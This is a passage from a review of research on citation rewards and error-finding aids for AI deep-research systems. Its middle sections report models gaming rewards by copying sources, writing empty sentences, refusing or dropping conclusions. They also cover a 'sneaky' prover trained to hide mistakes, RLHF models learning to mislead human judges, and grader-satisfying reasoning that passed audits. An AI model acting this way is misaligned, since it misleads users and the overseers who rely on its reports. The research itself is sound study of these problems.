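2. If a claim has citations, an LLM judge reads the cited snippets together and grades their support as full (r = 1), partial (r = 0.5) or none (r = 0).
3. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. If it does, r = 0, and otherwise r = 1.
4. The judge also decides whether the cited snippets are relevant to the claim (p = 1) or not (p = 0). A claim without citations gets p = 1.
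5. The claim's score is f = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0. F is the average of f over all claims.
6. A program computes V, the share of cited snippets that the system really retrieved. An answer with no citations gets V = 0.

The citation reward is then:

reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

For claim 2 in the four-day-week answer, "Output per hour rose", the score depends on what the judge makes of source B:

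| Judgement of claim 2 | r | p | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snippet supports it fully | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The snippet supports it partially | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The snippet is relevant but gives no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The claim has no citation and needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The judge should choose the third row, but it might well give the claim partial or even full marks if the snippet contains only B's headline.

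Suppose the judge gives claims 1 and 4 full marks, claim 2 partial marks and claim 3 none, and decides that claim 5 needs a citation, so it scores 0. Then F = (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.53. All the cited snippets exist, so V = 1 and the reward is 0.72. Deleting claim 5 would raise F to 0.67 and the reward to 0.80, so this part of the reward is higher when the answer omits its conclusion. The rubrics would have to offset this by rewarding answers that include one.

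A model can also add unnecessary citations without lowering its reward, because the judge grades all the snippets for a claim together. Adding C to claim 1 would not lower the reward as long as the combined text still seemed relevant and supported the claim. Citation precision, as Gao and colleagues define it, does penalise a citation that adds nothing.

### What the reward changed

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6% on a set of questions about scientific literature. OpenAI's deep research system, which is much larger but now old, scored 77.4% on precision and 43.1% on recall.

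These gains come from the whole reward, which includes the rubrics. To isolate the effect of the citation reward, Shao and colleagues made two copies of the model after 650 training steps and trained both for another 650, one with that reward and one without. The copy without it did slightly better on average over four benchmarks (61.2 against 60.6). Even on the benchmark where citation measures make up half the score, the two copies scored about the same (86.7 without the reward and 86.4 with it). Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics drove the improvement.

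The comparison can't show what happens without any citation reward, since both copies had already trained with it for 650 steps. The main run suggests that the reward's effect fades when training continues without it. The team switched the reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving results and the many calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped.

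*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later system, gives the rubrics a weight of 0.5 in the total reward, output format 0.2, citations 0.2 and the use of search tools 0.1. If its citation component combined F and V as DR Tulu's does, turning one unsupported claim into a fully supported one in a report with 40 claims would raise the total reward by 0.2 × 0.6 × 1/40 = 0.003. The gain would be this small whether the claim was a passing date or the one the conclusion depends on.

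### Teaching a model to find its own citation errors

DR Tulu's reward gives the whole report one number, so the model never learns directly which citation was bad. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineRef*, train a model to say so. It writes an answer from a handful of retrieved passages, labels each of its citations and then writes a corrected answer. The labels are:

- **Mismatch**: the passage doesn't support the sentence.
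- **Irrelevance**: the passage supports the sentence, but it has no bearing on the question.
- **Correct**: neither fault applies.

Citing B for "Output per hour rose" is a mismatch. If the answer had instead said that B used an online survey, the citation would match but be irrelevant to whether the firm should change its hours.

To build training examples, Peng and colleagues had the model write a first attempt. One small program scored how well each passage supported its sentence, and another judged relevance to the question. GPT-4o then used those labels to correct the attempt. The researchers kept a correction only if its citation quality and answer accuracy both passed set thresholds and improved on the first attempt. Requiring accuracy stops the model from learning to fix citations by removing useful content.

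After learning from these examples, the model generated its own, and the researchers kept those that passed the same test. Before training the model on the examples they kept, they replaced its labels with the programs' labels so that it wouldn't learn from its own misjudgements.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the labels, the attempt and the correction. Each correct label counts +1 and each wrong one −1, and the labelling reward is the average. In the four-day-week answer, A for claim 1 and C for claim 4 are correct, while B for claim 2 and both citations for claim 3 are mismatches. A model that mislabelled only B for claim 2 would get (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. The attempt and the correction each get +1 for meeting their quality thresholds and −1 otherwise. The correction gets another +1 if it is at least as good as the attempt on both measures, and −1 if not.

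With FineRef, a 7-billion-parameter model's citation F1 rose from 77.4 on first attempts to 84.7 after correction, and the share of expected answers the model included rose from 38.6% to 43.1%. A model that always gets a second try might make weaker first attempts than usual, so a fairer comparison is with a version trained without the labelling step. That version scored 79.4, against 85.2 for the full method. Asking GPT-4 for an overall verdict on the attempt instead of labelling each citation also did worse, scoring 81.1.

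Two people checked the programs' labels on 400 test samples and found more than 90% accurate. A different model graded the final results, so FineRef's scores can't come entirely from the quirks of the program that supplied its labels. The base models are old, though, and choosing among a few supplied passages is much easier than open web research.

A reader would want to see the labels, because each one identifies a particular citation and what is wrong with it. But the model uses them to improve the final answer, and Peng and colleagues didn't test whether they help readers. The labels would help least with the errors that remain after correction, many of which remain because the model labelled them "correct".

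### How models learn to copy

A program that rewards a model for supported sentences also rewards copying, because a source supports a sentence repeated from it almost by definition. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied a common reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. They call a sentence copied if at least half its words fall within runs of five or more words taken from the passages, and authored otherwise.

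In a sample of model answers that people had labelled, 12.2% of authored sentences lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Let s_a be the share of authored sentences with support, s_c the share of copied sentences with support, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is:

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose s_a is 0.80 and s_c is 0.95. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, R is 0.86. If it copies 70%, R rises to 0.905, although its own sentences are no more reliable than before.

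To see whether models would exploit this, Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also tried two common defences, penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour and penalising it for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. An empty sentence is one that the checking program accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

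| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model wrote short, mostly copied answers and left out much of what the questions asked for. Each penalty stopped the model from copying more but led it to another shortcut; with the copying penalty, it refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought all three runs had succeeded.

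GRPO makes the problem worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported sentence the model wrote itself. All three passed the support check, so GRPO strengthened them equally.

### Crediting only what the model writes

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit, grades each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, if it isn't empty and if the passages support it. For a sentence that passes the first two tests, let q be the checking program's probability that the passages support it. Its credit is:

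credit = 1 − ln q / ln 0.5, or 0 if q is 0.5 or less

A sentence with q = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.85 and one with q = 0.6 receives 0.26, so the model is rewarded more for sentences the checker is confident about. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question. In the example above, it made the model's own supported sentence more likely and the other two less likely.

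Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five question sets. In all 20 combinations, a judge that played no part in training found that a smaller share of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, with a median drop of 38%. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own, without copying more or refusing more often. In a blind check of one model's answers to 250 questions, people found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before the training and 24.8% after.

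Readers may not notice much difference. When people compared 75 pairs of answers, they preferred the new answer in 22 and the original in 12, and had no preference in the other 41. Two LLM judges rated the new answers about level with the originals. All the other methods also raised the average reward above the original models', but neither judge rated any method's answers above the originals.

The method has gaps that matter for research reports. It detects copying by matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. Trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't answer the question and a refusal would have been better. Because the passages must support each sentence, the method would correctly give Claim 5 no credit, but it might also give none to a sound conclusion that the model infers from several passages and that no passage states.

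A marked quotation lets the reader compare a claim with the source's own words. Copying becomes a problem when a model fills an answer with unmarked sentences from its sources to avoid writing claims that could be wrong.

### Citations to works that don't exist

A cruder reward would depend only on whether an answer has citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asks whether models invent references because their training rewarded answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to assess. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

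The study used 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for real but rarely cited ones and a third for works that don't exist. Twelve open models from three families answered every question under four different prompts, without search tools. Each family had a base version, trained only to predict text, and three later versions. Developers make the later versions by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by training on preferences or rewards.

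Asking for citations had opposite effects on the two groups. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation:

| Models | Plain question | Question asking for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Later versions | 34.2% | 73.7% |

A longer answer has more room for false references, so a third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning citations. The later versions' fabrication rate was about 28 percentage points lower with that prompt, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. The base models' low rates are less impressive because these models rarely cited anything. A fourth base model, added afterwards, behaved like the later versions, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when the question asked for citations.

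Naboulsi's registered prediction failed. It held that if rewards teach models to fabricate, fabrication should rise most on questions about obscure but real works, where a model is unlikely to know the reference and the incentive to invent one is strongest. Fabrication rose about as much on questions about well-known works. With the original twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, and the resulting estimate was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction.

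Most of the increase was also already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards, which is evidence against rewards as the main cause. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, and a model that obeys "cite two sources" without being able to look anything up will invent them. Naboulsi's own answer is "possibly, but not proven".

Another experiment shows that a careless reward would mainly encourage more citations. Naboulsi trained a simple model to tell base answers from later ones using only the number of citations, their format, and whether the author names and journals looked plausible. On a different family of models, it picked the later version's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The number of citations therefore mattered much more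 than how scholarly they looked. A reward like this would score claim 3, which has two citations and no support, above claim 1, which has one good citation.

The practical remedy is to check that cited works exist before rewarding them. DR Tulu's reward does this through V, which gives no credit for citing a snippet the system never retrieved. This prevents rewards for invented sources but not for real sources that fail to support their claims, which are now the more common fault in systems that search the web. If every citation in a report led to a retrieved snippet but none supported its claim, V would be 1 and F would be 0, so the citation reward would still be 0.4.

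### Training for a weaker checker

Rewarding a model for citing sources makes its evidence available, but its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion can still be hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, hoping that people would find them easier to check too (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). OpenAI also trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise other models' answers.

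The game has a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The prover solves grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and a prompt tells it to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Each round goes as follows:

1. Collect helpful and sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, in equal numbers.
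2. Train the verifier to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.
3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning in both roles, using the new verifier's scores.
4. Start the next round with the improved prover's solutions.

Without the sneaky solutions, the verifier might learn to accept anything that looks tidy. As it gets better at spotting flaws, the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from convincing wrong ones.

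The formal version of the reward puts correctness before persuasion. Suppose that, in the helpful role, the prover writes three solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Rank by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.4 | 2 |
| Wrong but convincing | 0.95 | 3 |

A wrong solution never receives a higher reward than a correct one, whatever score the verifier gives it. Among correct solutions, those with higher verifier scores receive higher rewards.

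Kirchner and colleagues define success by two properties. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same model family. They prove that, for provers with unlimited computing power, both properties hold if and only if the game has a certain kind of equilibrium. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the experiments test approximate versions.

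### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to give correct answers. It became highly accurate, but people working under a time limit found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training with a prover-verifier game produced solutions that stayed easier to check. These were more accurate than the original model's solutions but less accurate than the first prover's. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

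Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though training used only the small verifier and known answers, not human ratings. This is good evidence that what helps a weaker model check an answer can also help a person. The verifiers also became harder to fool, even with kinds of attack that weren't in their training.

Meanwhile, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Its errors grew subtler, and GPT-4 rated more of its individual steps as correct. The same process trained the prover both to write checkable solutions and to hide mistakes, and only the prompt determined which role it played. Researchers can use the sneaky role to test checkers, but a developer would need to be sure that a released model never adopts it.

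Applying the game to deep research would be hard because the reward depends on known answers, which most research questions don't have. The sneaky writer could insert a known error into a sound report, as Huang and colleagues did to test their specialists. The label would be reliable for the inserted error, but not for errors already in the report.

The human test also measured whether people could tell if a solution was right, not whether they could find the faulty step. These are close to the same task in a short mathematics problem, but a reader of a report with 40 claims could correctly sense that something is wrong without knowing where.

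### When training hides errors

Training on human approval alone can make wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, using rewards based on what people would approve. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, although nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people with limited time accepted incorrect answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

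The results of Wen and colleagues are consistent with those of Kirchner and colleagues because the two studies used different rewards. If only approval is rewarded, the wrong but convincing solution in the table above ranks first. Kirchner and colleagues could rank it last because they knew the right answers. When human judges can't tell whether a research report is correct, rewarding their approval is closer to what Wen and colleagues did. This is how training could select for the mistakes reviewers miss, as Bowkis and colleagues worry.

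More recent work suggests that general-purpose detectors won't easily find such errors. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a probe trained on deliberate deception failed to catch unintended deception. Naboulsi found a similar limit with fabricated citations in an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones did no better than chance on citations. But on new questions, a probe trained on citations labelled real or fabricated would correctly rank a real and a fabricated citation about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector may therefore need examples of the specific kind of error it is meant to find, and the errors that people miss are the hardest to collect.

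Naboulsi also describes a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable grading. In 27% of runs, they flagged reasoning aimed at satisfying the grader. This behavior spread well beyond the training tasks, yet the developers' standard audits rated the model as well behaved as before. The setting was extreme by design, but the result is a reason to test a model's answers for kinds of error that its reward didn't cover.

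### Can training make errors locatable?

The case for training as a solution rests on three premises:

1. A program can grade whether sources support a claim.
2. A model can't cheaply raise that grade without supporting its claims better.
3. Answers that are easier for a program to check are also easier for a person to check.

The evidence for the first premise is good when a judge compares one claim with a short passage. Judges in several citation audits agreed with people almost as well as people agree with each other, and people who checked FineRef's labels confirmed most of them. The premise is much weaker for conclusions. Even the best judge in Singha Roy and colleagues' study of smoothing often didn't match a human's exact score. That judge scored most of DR Tulu's main conclusions as going materially further than their evidence. A model can therefore score well on citations while its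 conclusions remain unreliable.

The copying experiment shows that the second premise is false for a simple reward. A defender could answer that Authored-Sentence Credit fixed the shortcuts Pham and colleagues had found, and that the models didn't switch to paraphrasing, since close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. That supports the more modest claim that researchers can block a shortcut once they know about it. It is weaker evidence about stronger models or longer training, which could lead to shortcuts that nobody has measured.

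The mathematics experiment directly supports the third premise, because people got better at checking solutions written for a small verifier. But its reward depended on known answers. Neither DR Tulu nor FineRef tested whether readers find errors faster in the trained models' answers. Band and colleagues' work on linguistic calibration comes closer, since it rewards answers for their effect on a reader's forecasts, but it also needs questions with known answers.

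Even if all three premises were true, the argument would need a fourth, that the reward covers the errors that matter. Grading the support for each claim can't detect that an answer has left out source D. DR Tulu's rubrics could detect this in principle. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and the program that writes the rubrics receives all eight and their search results. If only one answer mentioned that most four-day-week trials had no control group, the program could add this as a criterion, and the other seven would lose marks for omitting it.

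This works only if at least one of the eight answers includes the warning, because the training program discards any criterion added this way if all eight answers score the same on it. If every answer omits the warning, the omission produces no difference in reward, and the model can't learn from it unless the warning was already in the rubric that the program wrote from its first search.

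## Whether readers find planted errors

Training can make an answer's errors easier to find, but a reader still has to look for them. Researchers test how well readers do this by planting errors, or inserting mistakes on purpose, and counting how many each reader catches. Other experiments use mistakes a model made by itself, or measure only how much people trust an answer. Trust is a weaker measure, because people can trust an answer less without finding anything wrong in it.

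### Most readers don't check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and people rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations, which were either web pages relevant to the answer or pages picked at random from the citations for other people's questions.

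Citations raised trust. The researchers report that even random citations did so, though less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The experiment counted a citation as checked if someone moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the page's address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%), and 58% of the people who saw citations never did. Answers that people checked received lower ratings. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A glance at an irrelevant address may have been enough to cancel the benefit of having a citation. But people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

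*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Each person read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, with text taken from Google's AI Overviews. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing a link with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference to trust.

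This supports the common warning that bad references make people trust an answer, but the effect is small. Only one link per altered answer was bad, so a person who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong. People who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page. Li and Aral found no sign that people noticed bad links, even on the first question, where people spent the most time.

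Two of the nine answers also contained real mistakes. One, about how governments fight inflation, included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A reader could have found that error from the title alone, but the experiment didn't record whether anyone did.

People also seldom open sources when their task is to find the right answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people each received sources for four of their eight questions, and 189 of them never clicked one. People opened at least one source in about 26% of the cases where they could, compared with 64% in an earlier think-aloud study by the same team. The studies differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to expect less checking in ordinary use than in a laboratory.

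### Full text, passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, ran the clearest test of which aid helps people catch errors. They recruited 162 people in the United States and gave each of them three news articles about research on threatened animals. For each article, an AI system had filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Each person judged all 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

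On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers asked the same model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail. One article reported on researchers in Scotland who left food out for predators to protect the nests of a rare bird. The correct answer for the main finding was that nest predation fell from 53% to 22% and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. The planted answer was a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

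Each person had one of three aids:

- the full article as a PDF
- the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer and its field name
- an AI explanation of the answer

The table shows the average results for each group of 54 people. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.

| Aid | Answers accepted | Judgements right | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
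| Retrieved passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The explanation seems almost as good as the full article and takes just over half the time, so someone who looked only at accuracy and speed might choose it.

That would be a mistake, because a person who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 70% of the time. The acceptance rates make it possible to estimate how many errors each group caught. Let r be the share of correct answers that a group accepted and w the share of wrong answers it accepted. Then:

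acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second from the first gives acceptance − accuracy = 0.6w − 0.3, so:

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, w = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.60, so these people accepted about 60% of the errors.

| Aid | Errors caught (derived estimate) | Correct answers accepted (derived estimate) |
|---|---|---|
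| Full article | 74% | 91% |
| Retrieved passages | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% |

The estimates assume that exactly 30% of the answers each group judged were wrong. In the paper's own tests on the wrong answers, the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups, which supports the main result. It is less certain that passages are better than the full article, because the passages group caught more errors partly by being more suspicious, and it also rejected more correct answers.

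The explanation group missed most of the errors but felt as sure of its judgements as the other groups did. It trusted the explanations about as much as the other groups trusted the passages or the article, but it trusted the AI system that wrote the answers more than they did. It rated the system 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the full-article group and 4.3 for the passages group.

How the researchers produced the explanations probably accounts for much of this result. They gave a model the article and the proposed answer, and told it to justify the answer. When the answer was wrong, the model's output sometimes identified it as incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they often mistook a defence of the answer for a check. The experiment is therefore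 strong evidence against one-sided justifications, but weaker evidence about explanations from a system used to find faults. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations arguing both sides reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

People given explanations checked more answers in the same time than people given the full article, but they missed a larger share of the errors, so they found errors no faster. In ten minutes of checking, people caught roughly 2.9 errors with explanations, 2.9 with the full article and 4.4 with passages, as estimated from the derived detection rates and the checking times.

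### Answers that draw on more of the text

Irons and colleagues also separated short facts, such as the location of a study, from answers that summarised or listed information from several parts of an article. People found the second group, which is closer to the claims in a deep research report, harder to judge in all three conditions.

For short facts, accuracy did not differ between the aids. For synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

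The groups' acceptance rates also differed more for synthesized answers. People with explanations accepted far more of these answers than the other groups did, while people with passages accepted fewer than people with the full article. This last difference may be because three paragraphs often confirmed only part of a summary, and people rejected what they couldn't confirm. In the four-day-week answer, one paragraph from source A would confirm "Burnout fell". But a reader with three paragraphs might reject "The gain held across sectors" because none of them covered every sector. Rejecting that claim is correct, but the same habit would also lead the reader to reject accurate summaries.

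### Sources compared with explanations

Kim and colleagues asked participants factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw eight answers from an AI system, half of them wrong, and then gave their own. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages, most of which appeared accurate.

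| Format of the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI in either case. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to an answer that had sources eliminated most of the sources' benefit.

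An explanation can still raise overall accuracy if the AI is usually right. Compared with showing sources alone, adding an explanation raised readers' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. The two effects balance when the AI is right about 57% of the time (0.57 × 6.5 ≈ 0.43 × 8.7). Above that level, a developer who measured only overall accuracy would add explanations, even though readers would then catch fewer errors.

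When the AI was wrong, people who clicked at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general. They still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time, after opening a page that probably contained the right one.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of them in Brazil. People were right 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. But there were only three contradictory explanations, and the contradictions had arisen by chance, so those questions may have differed in other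 ways.

Contradictions are still promising clues because a reader can spot one without opening a source. The four-day-week answer nearly contradicts itself by saying that the gain held across sectors and then that one factory saw none. Kim and colleagues suggest having a program find and highlight such conflicts. About 70% of people agreed with the self-contradictory answers, so most readers would probably need the highlighting.

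### Marks that show uncertainty

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether confidence marks help people decide when to believe an AI answer. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half of these answers were wrong. The model made the mistakes itself, so they were not planted. People could follow links in the answer or use a search panel before deciding.

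One group saw no marks, and each of the others saw the model's uncertainty in a different form:

- **Whole answer:** a bar showed one percentage for the entire response.
- **Argument graph:** a diagram showed the main claim, the arguments for and against it, and a percentage for each. It used the method of Freedman and colleagues.
- **Words:** red shading showed how uncertain the model was about each word.

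| Marks | People right overall | People right when the AI was wrong | People agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 52.8% | 67.4% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 43.7% | 65.7% |
| Argument graph | 64.6% | 49.4% | 66.9% |
| Words | 64.8% | 41.7% | 73.0% |

None of the marks improved accuracy. In the sample, people with marks did worse on the AI's wrong answers than people without them, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the marks changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Word-level marks did lead to a statistically significant increase in agreement with the AI.

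The argument graph reduced checking instead. The paper reports that people who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no marks. One of the confidence ranges for link clicks extends above 100%, so these figures may be average numbers of clicks, but either way people with the graph used the links less. They also made fewer web searches. One of them wrote that they hadn't verified an answer because the tool seemed to summarise "all key information".

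This is a problem for using an argument graph to show readers what to check, because they may treat looking at the graph as the check. The arguments and the percentages come from the same model as the answer, so a reader who studies only the graph has no independent evidence.

The marks were also poor guides to errors. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used uncorrected uncertainty estimates, like those current systems might show, and such estimates are often too confident when the answer is wrong. Word-level shading also reflects uncertainty about wording, so if "Output per hour rose" has no shading and a harmless adjective is bright red, the reader may worry about the adjective and accept the claim. This could explain the higher agreement, but the experiment didn't test it.

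The questions were also hard. One participant reported checking carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. With accurate marks, people might have found the right sentence, but they would still have needed to understand the medical evidence. So the study doesn't show that well-calibrated marks on ordinary claims would fail.

Li and Aral tested another kind of mark by highlighting text in which the AI supposedly had high or low confidence. This lowered trust in the whole answer by 0.16 points, even when some of the highlighting showed high confidence. People also spent about five seconds less on each page, although a mark that shows doubt should make them look more closely at the doubtful part.

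### Tracing a number to its calculation

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is a calculation, so there is no passage to quote. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for analysing visits to a website, described in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. When a reader hovers over a number in the chatbot's answer, a panel shows the steps that produced that number.

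In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between adding an item to the cart and starting to pay. The panel shows that the program selected visits from mobile devices in South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added an item to the cart and 36.0% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is correct as a share of all those visits. Without the steps, a manager might read it as a share of people with something in their cart, which would be 31.3 / 67.3, or about 47%.

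The researchers tested the panels in two experiments, each with 90 people divided equally among three groups. One group saw only the chatbot's statements. Another also saw the code behind them, which many commercial chatbots offer. The third saw the panel of steps for each number. People rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 to +3.

All ten statements in the first experiment were correct. The average rating was 0.93 with no support, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with panels. The higher ratings with code and panels are a good result only because the statements were true. An aid that made every statement look convincing, true or false, could have produced the same ratings.

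For the second experiment, the researchers planted errors in four of the ten statements. In one, a figure of 1,844 became "over 2,000". In another, the analysis was supposed to cover people aged 45 to 70, but the step that selected that age group was missing, so the result covered everyone.

| Support | Rating of correct statements | Rating of incorrect statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |
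| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel of steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without support, people rated the false statements somewhat higher than the true ones, so the wording did not reveal the errors. They rated the false statements close to zero on average with code, and as clearly inaccurate with panels.

However, the system also coloured each false claim red, and the panel highlighted in red the value that conflicted with it. To identify an error, participants only had to believe a warning that was always right, and they mostly did. No group saw the steps without the red marks, so it's unknown how many errors people would have found from the steps alone.

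A real checker would also miss some errors. If it made the same mistake as the original analysis and did not select the age group, its result would agree with the false statement, which would then appear in blue, the colour for correct claims. People readily believed the red marks, so they might well believe a mistaken blue one.

The overall ratings show why trust is a bad target for developers. People who saw the red marks rated the chatbot's reliability at 0.77 on average, while people who saw code rated it at 1.80. A company that wanted users to think well of its chatbot would have a reason to choose the code, even though people who saw it missed more of the errors.

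### Unfolding a citation in small steps

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, tried to make the path from a claim to its evidence shorter, without giving readers a verdict on the claim. Their tool works as follows:

1. The reader clicks a cited sentence, and the tool splits it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, coloured bars show how many excerpts support or contradict it.
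3. The reader opens the list and reads the excerpts.
4. The reader can jump from an excerpt to its highlighted place in the source, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
5. If the excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can open relevant excerpts from that paper too.

The tool searches every source the answer cites, including those cited for other sentences. For "The gain held across sectors", it could show the factory result from source C as contradicting evidence, even though the claim cites only A and B. Like SmoothScore, it can't show evidence from a source the answer doesn't cite, and its developers acknowledge this limit.

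Fifteen students with experience of scientific papers used the new tool for one task and an existing program for asking questions about papers for another. In each task, they had ten minutes to examine the evidence for a claim, then rewrote the claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.0 with the new tool and 2.9 with the existing program. The claims rewritten after using the new tool were also more specific and more faithful to the sources.

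One participant said that with the ordinary program, they had to think of questions from the opposing point of view themselves. The new tool displayed contradicting excerpts automatically, and seven of the 15 participants used a filter to view them. These excerpts could help readers correct answers that smooth over disagreements between sources.

The study planted no errors and told people which claim to examine, so it measured how well they could correct a claim but not whether they could find one that needed correcting. It also doesn't show which part of the tool helped. The researchers found some sources by hand and prepared the material in advance, because the program is too slow for everyday use.

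### Why some aids helped and others didn't

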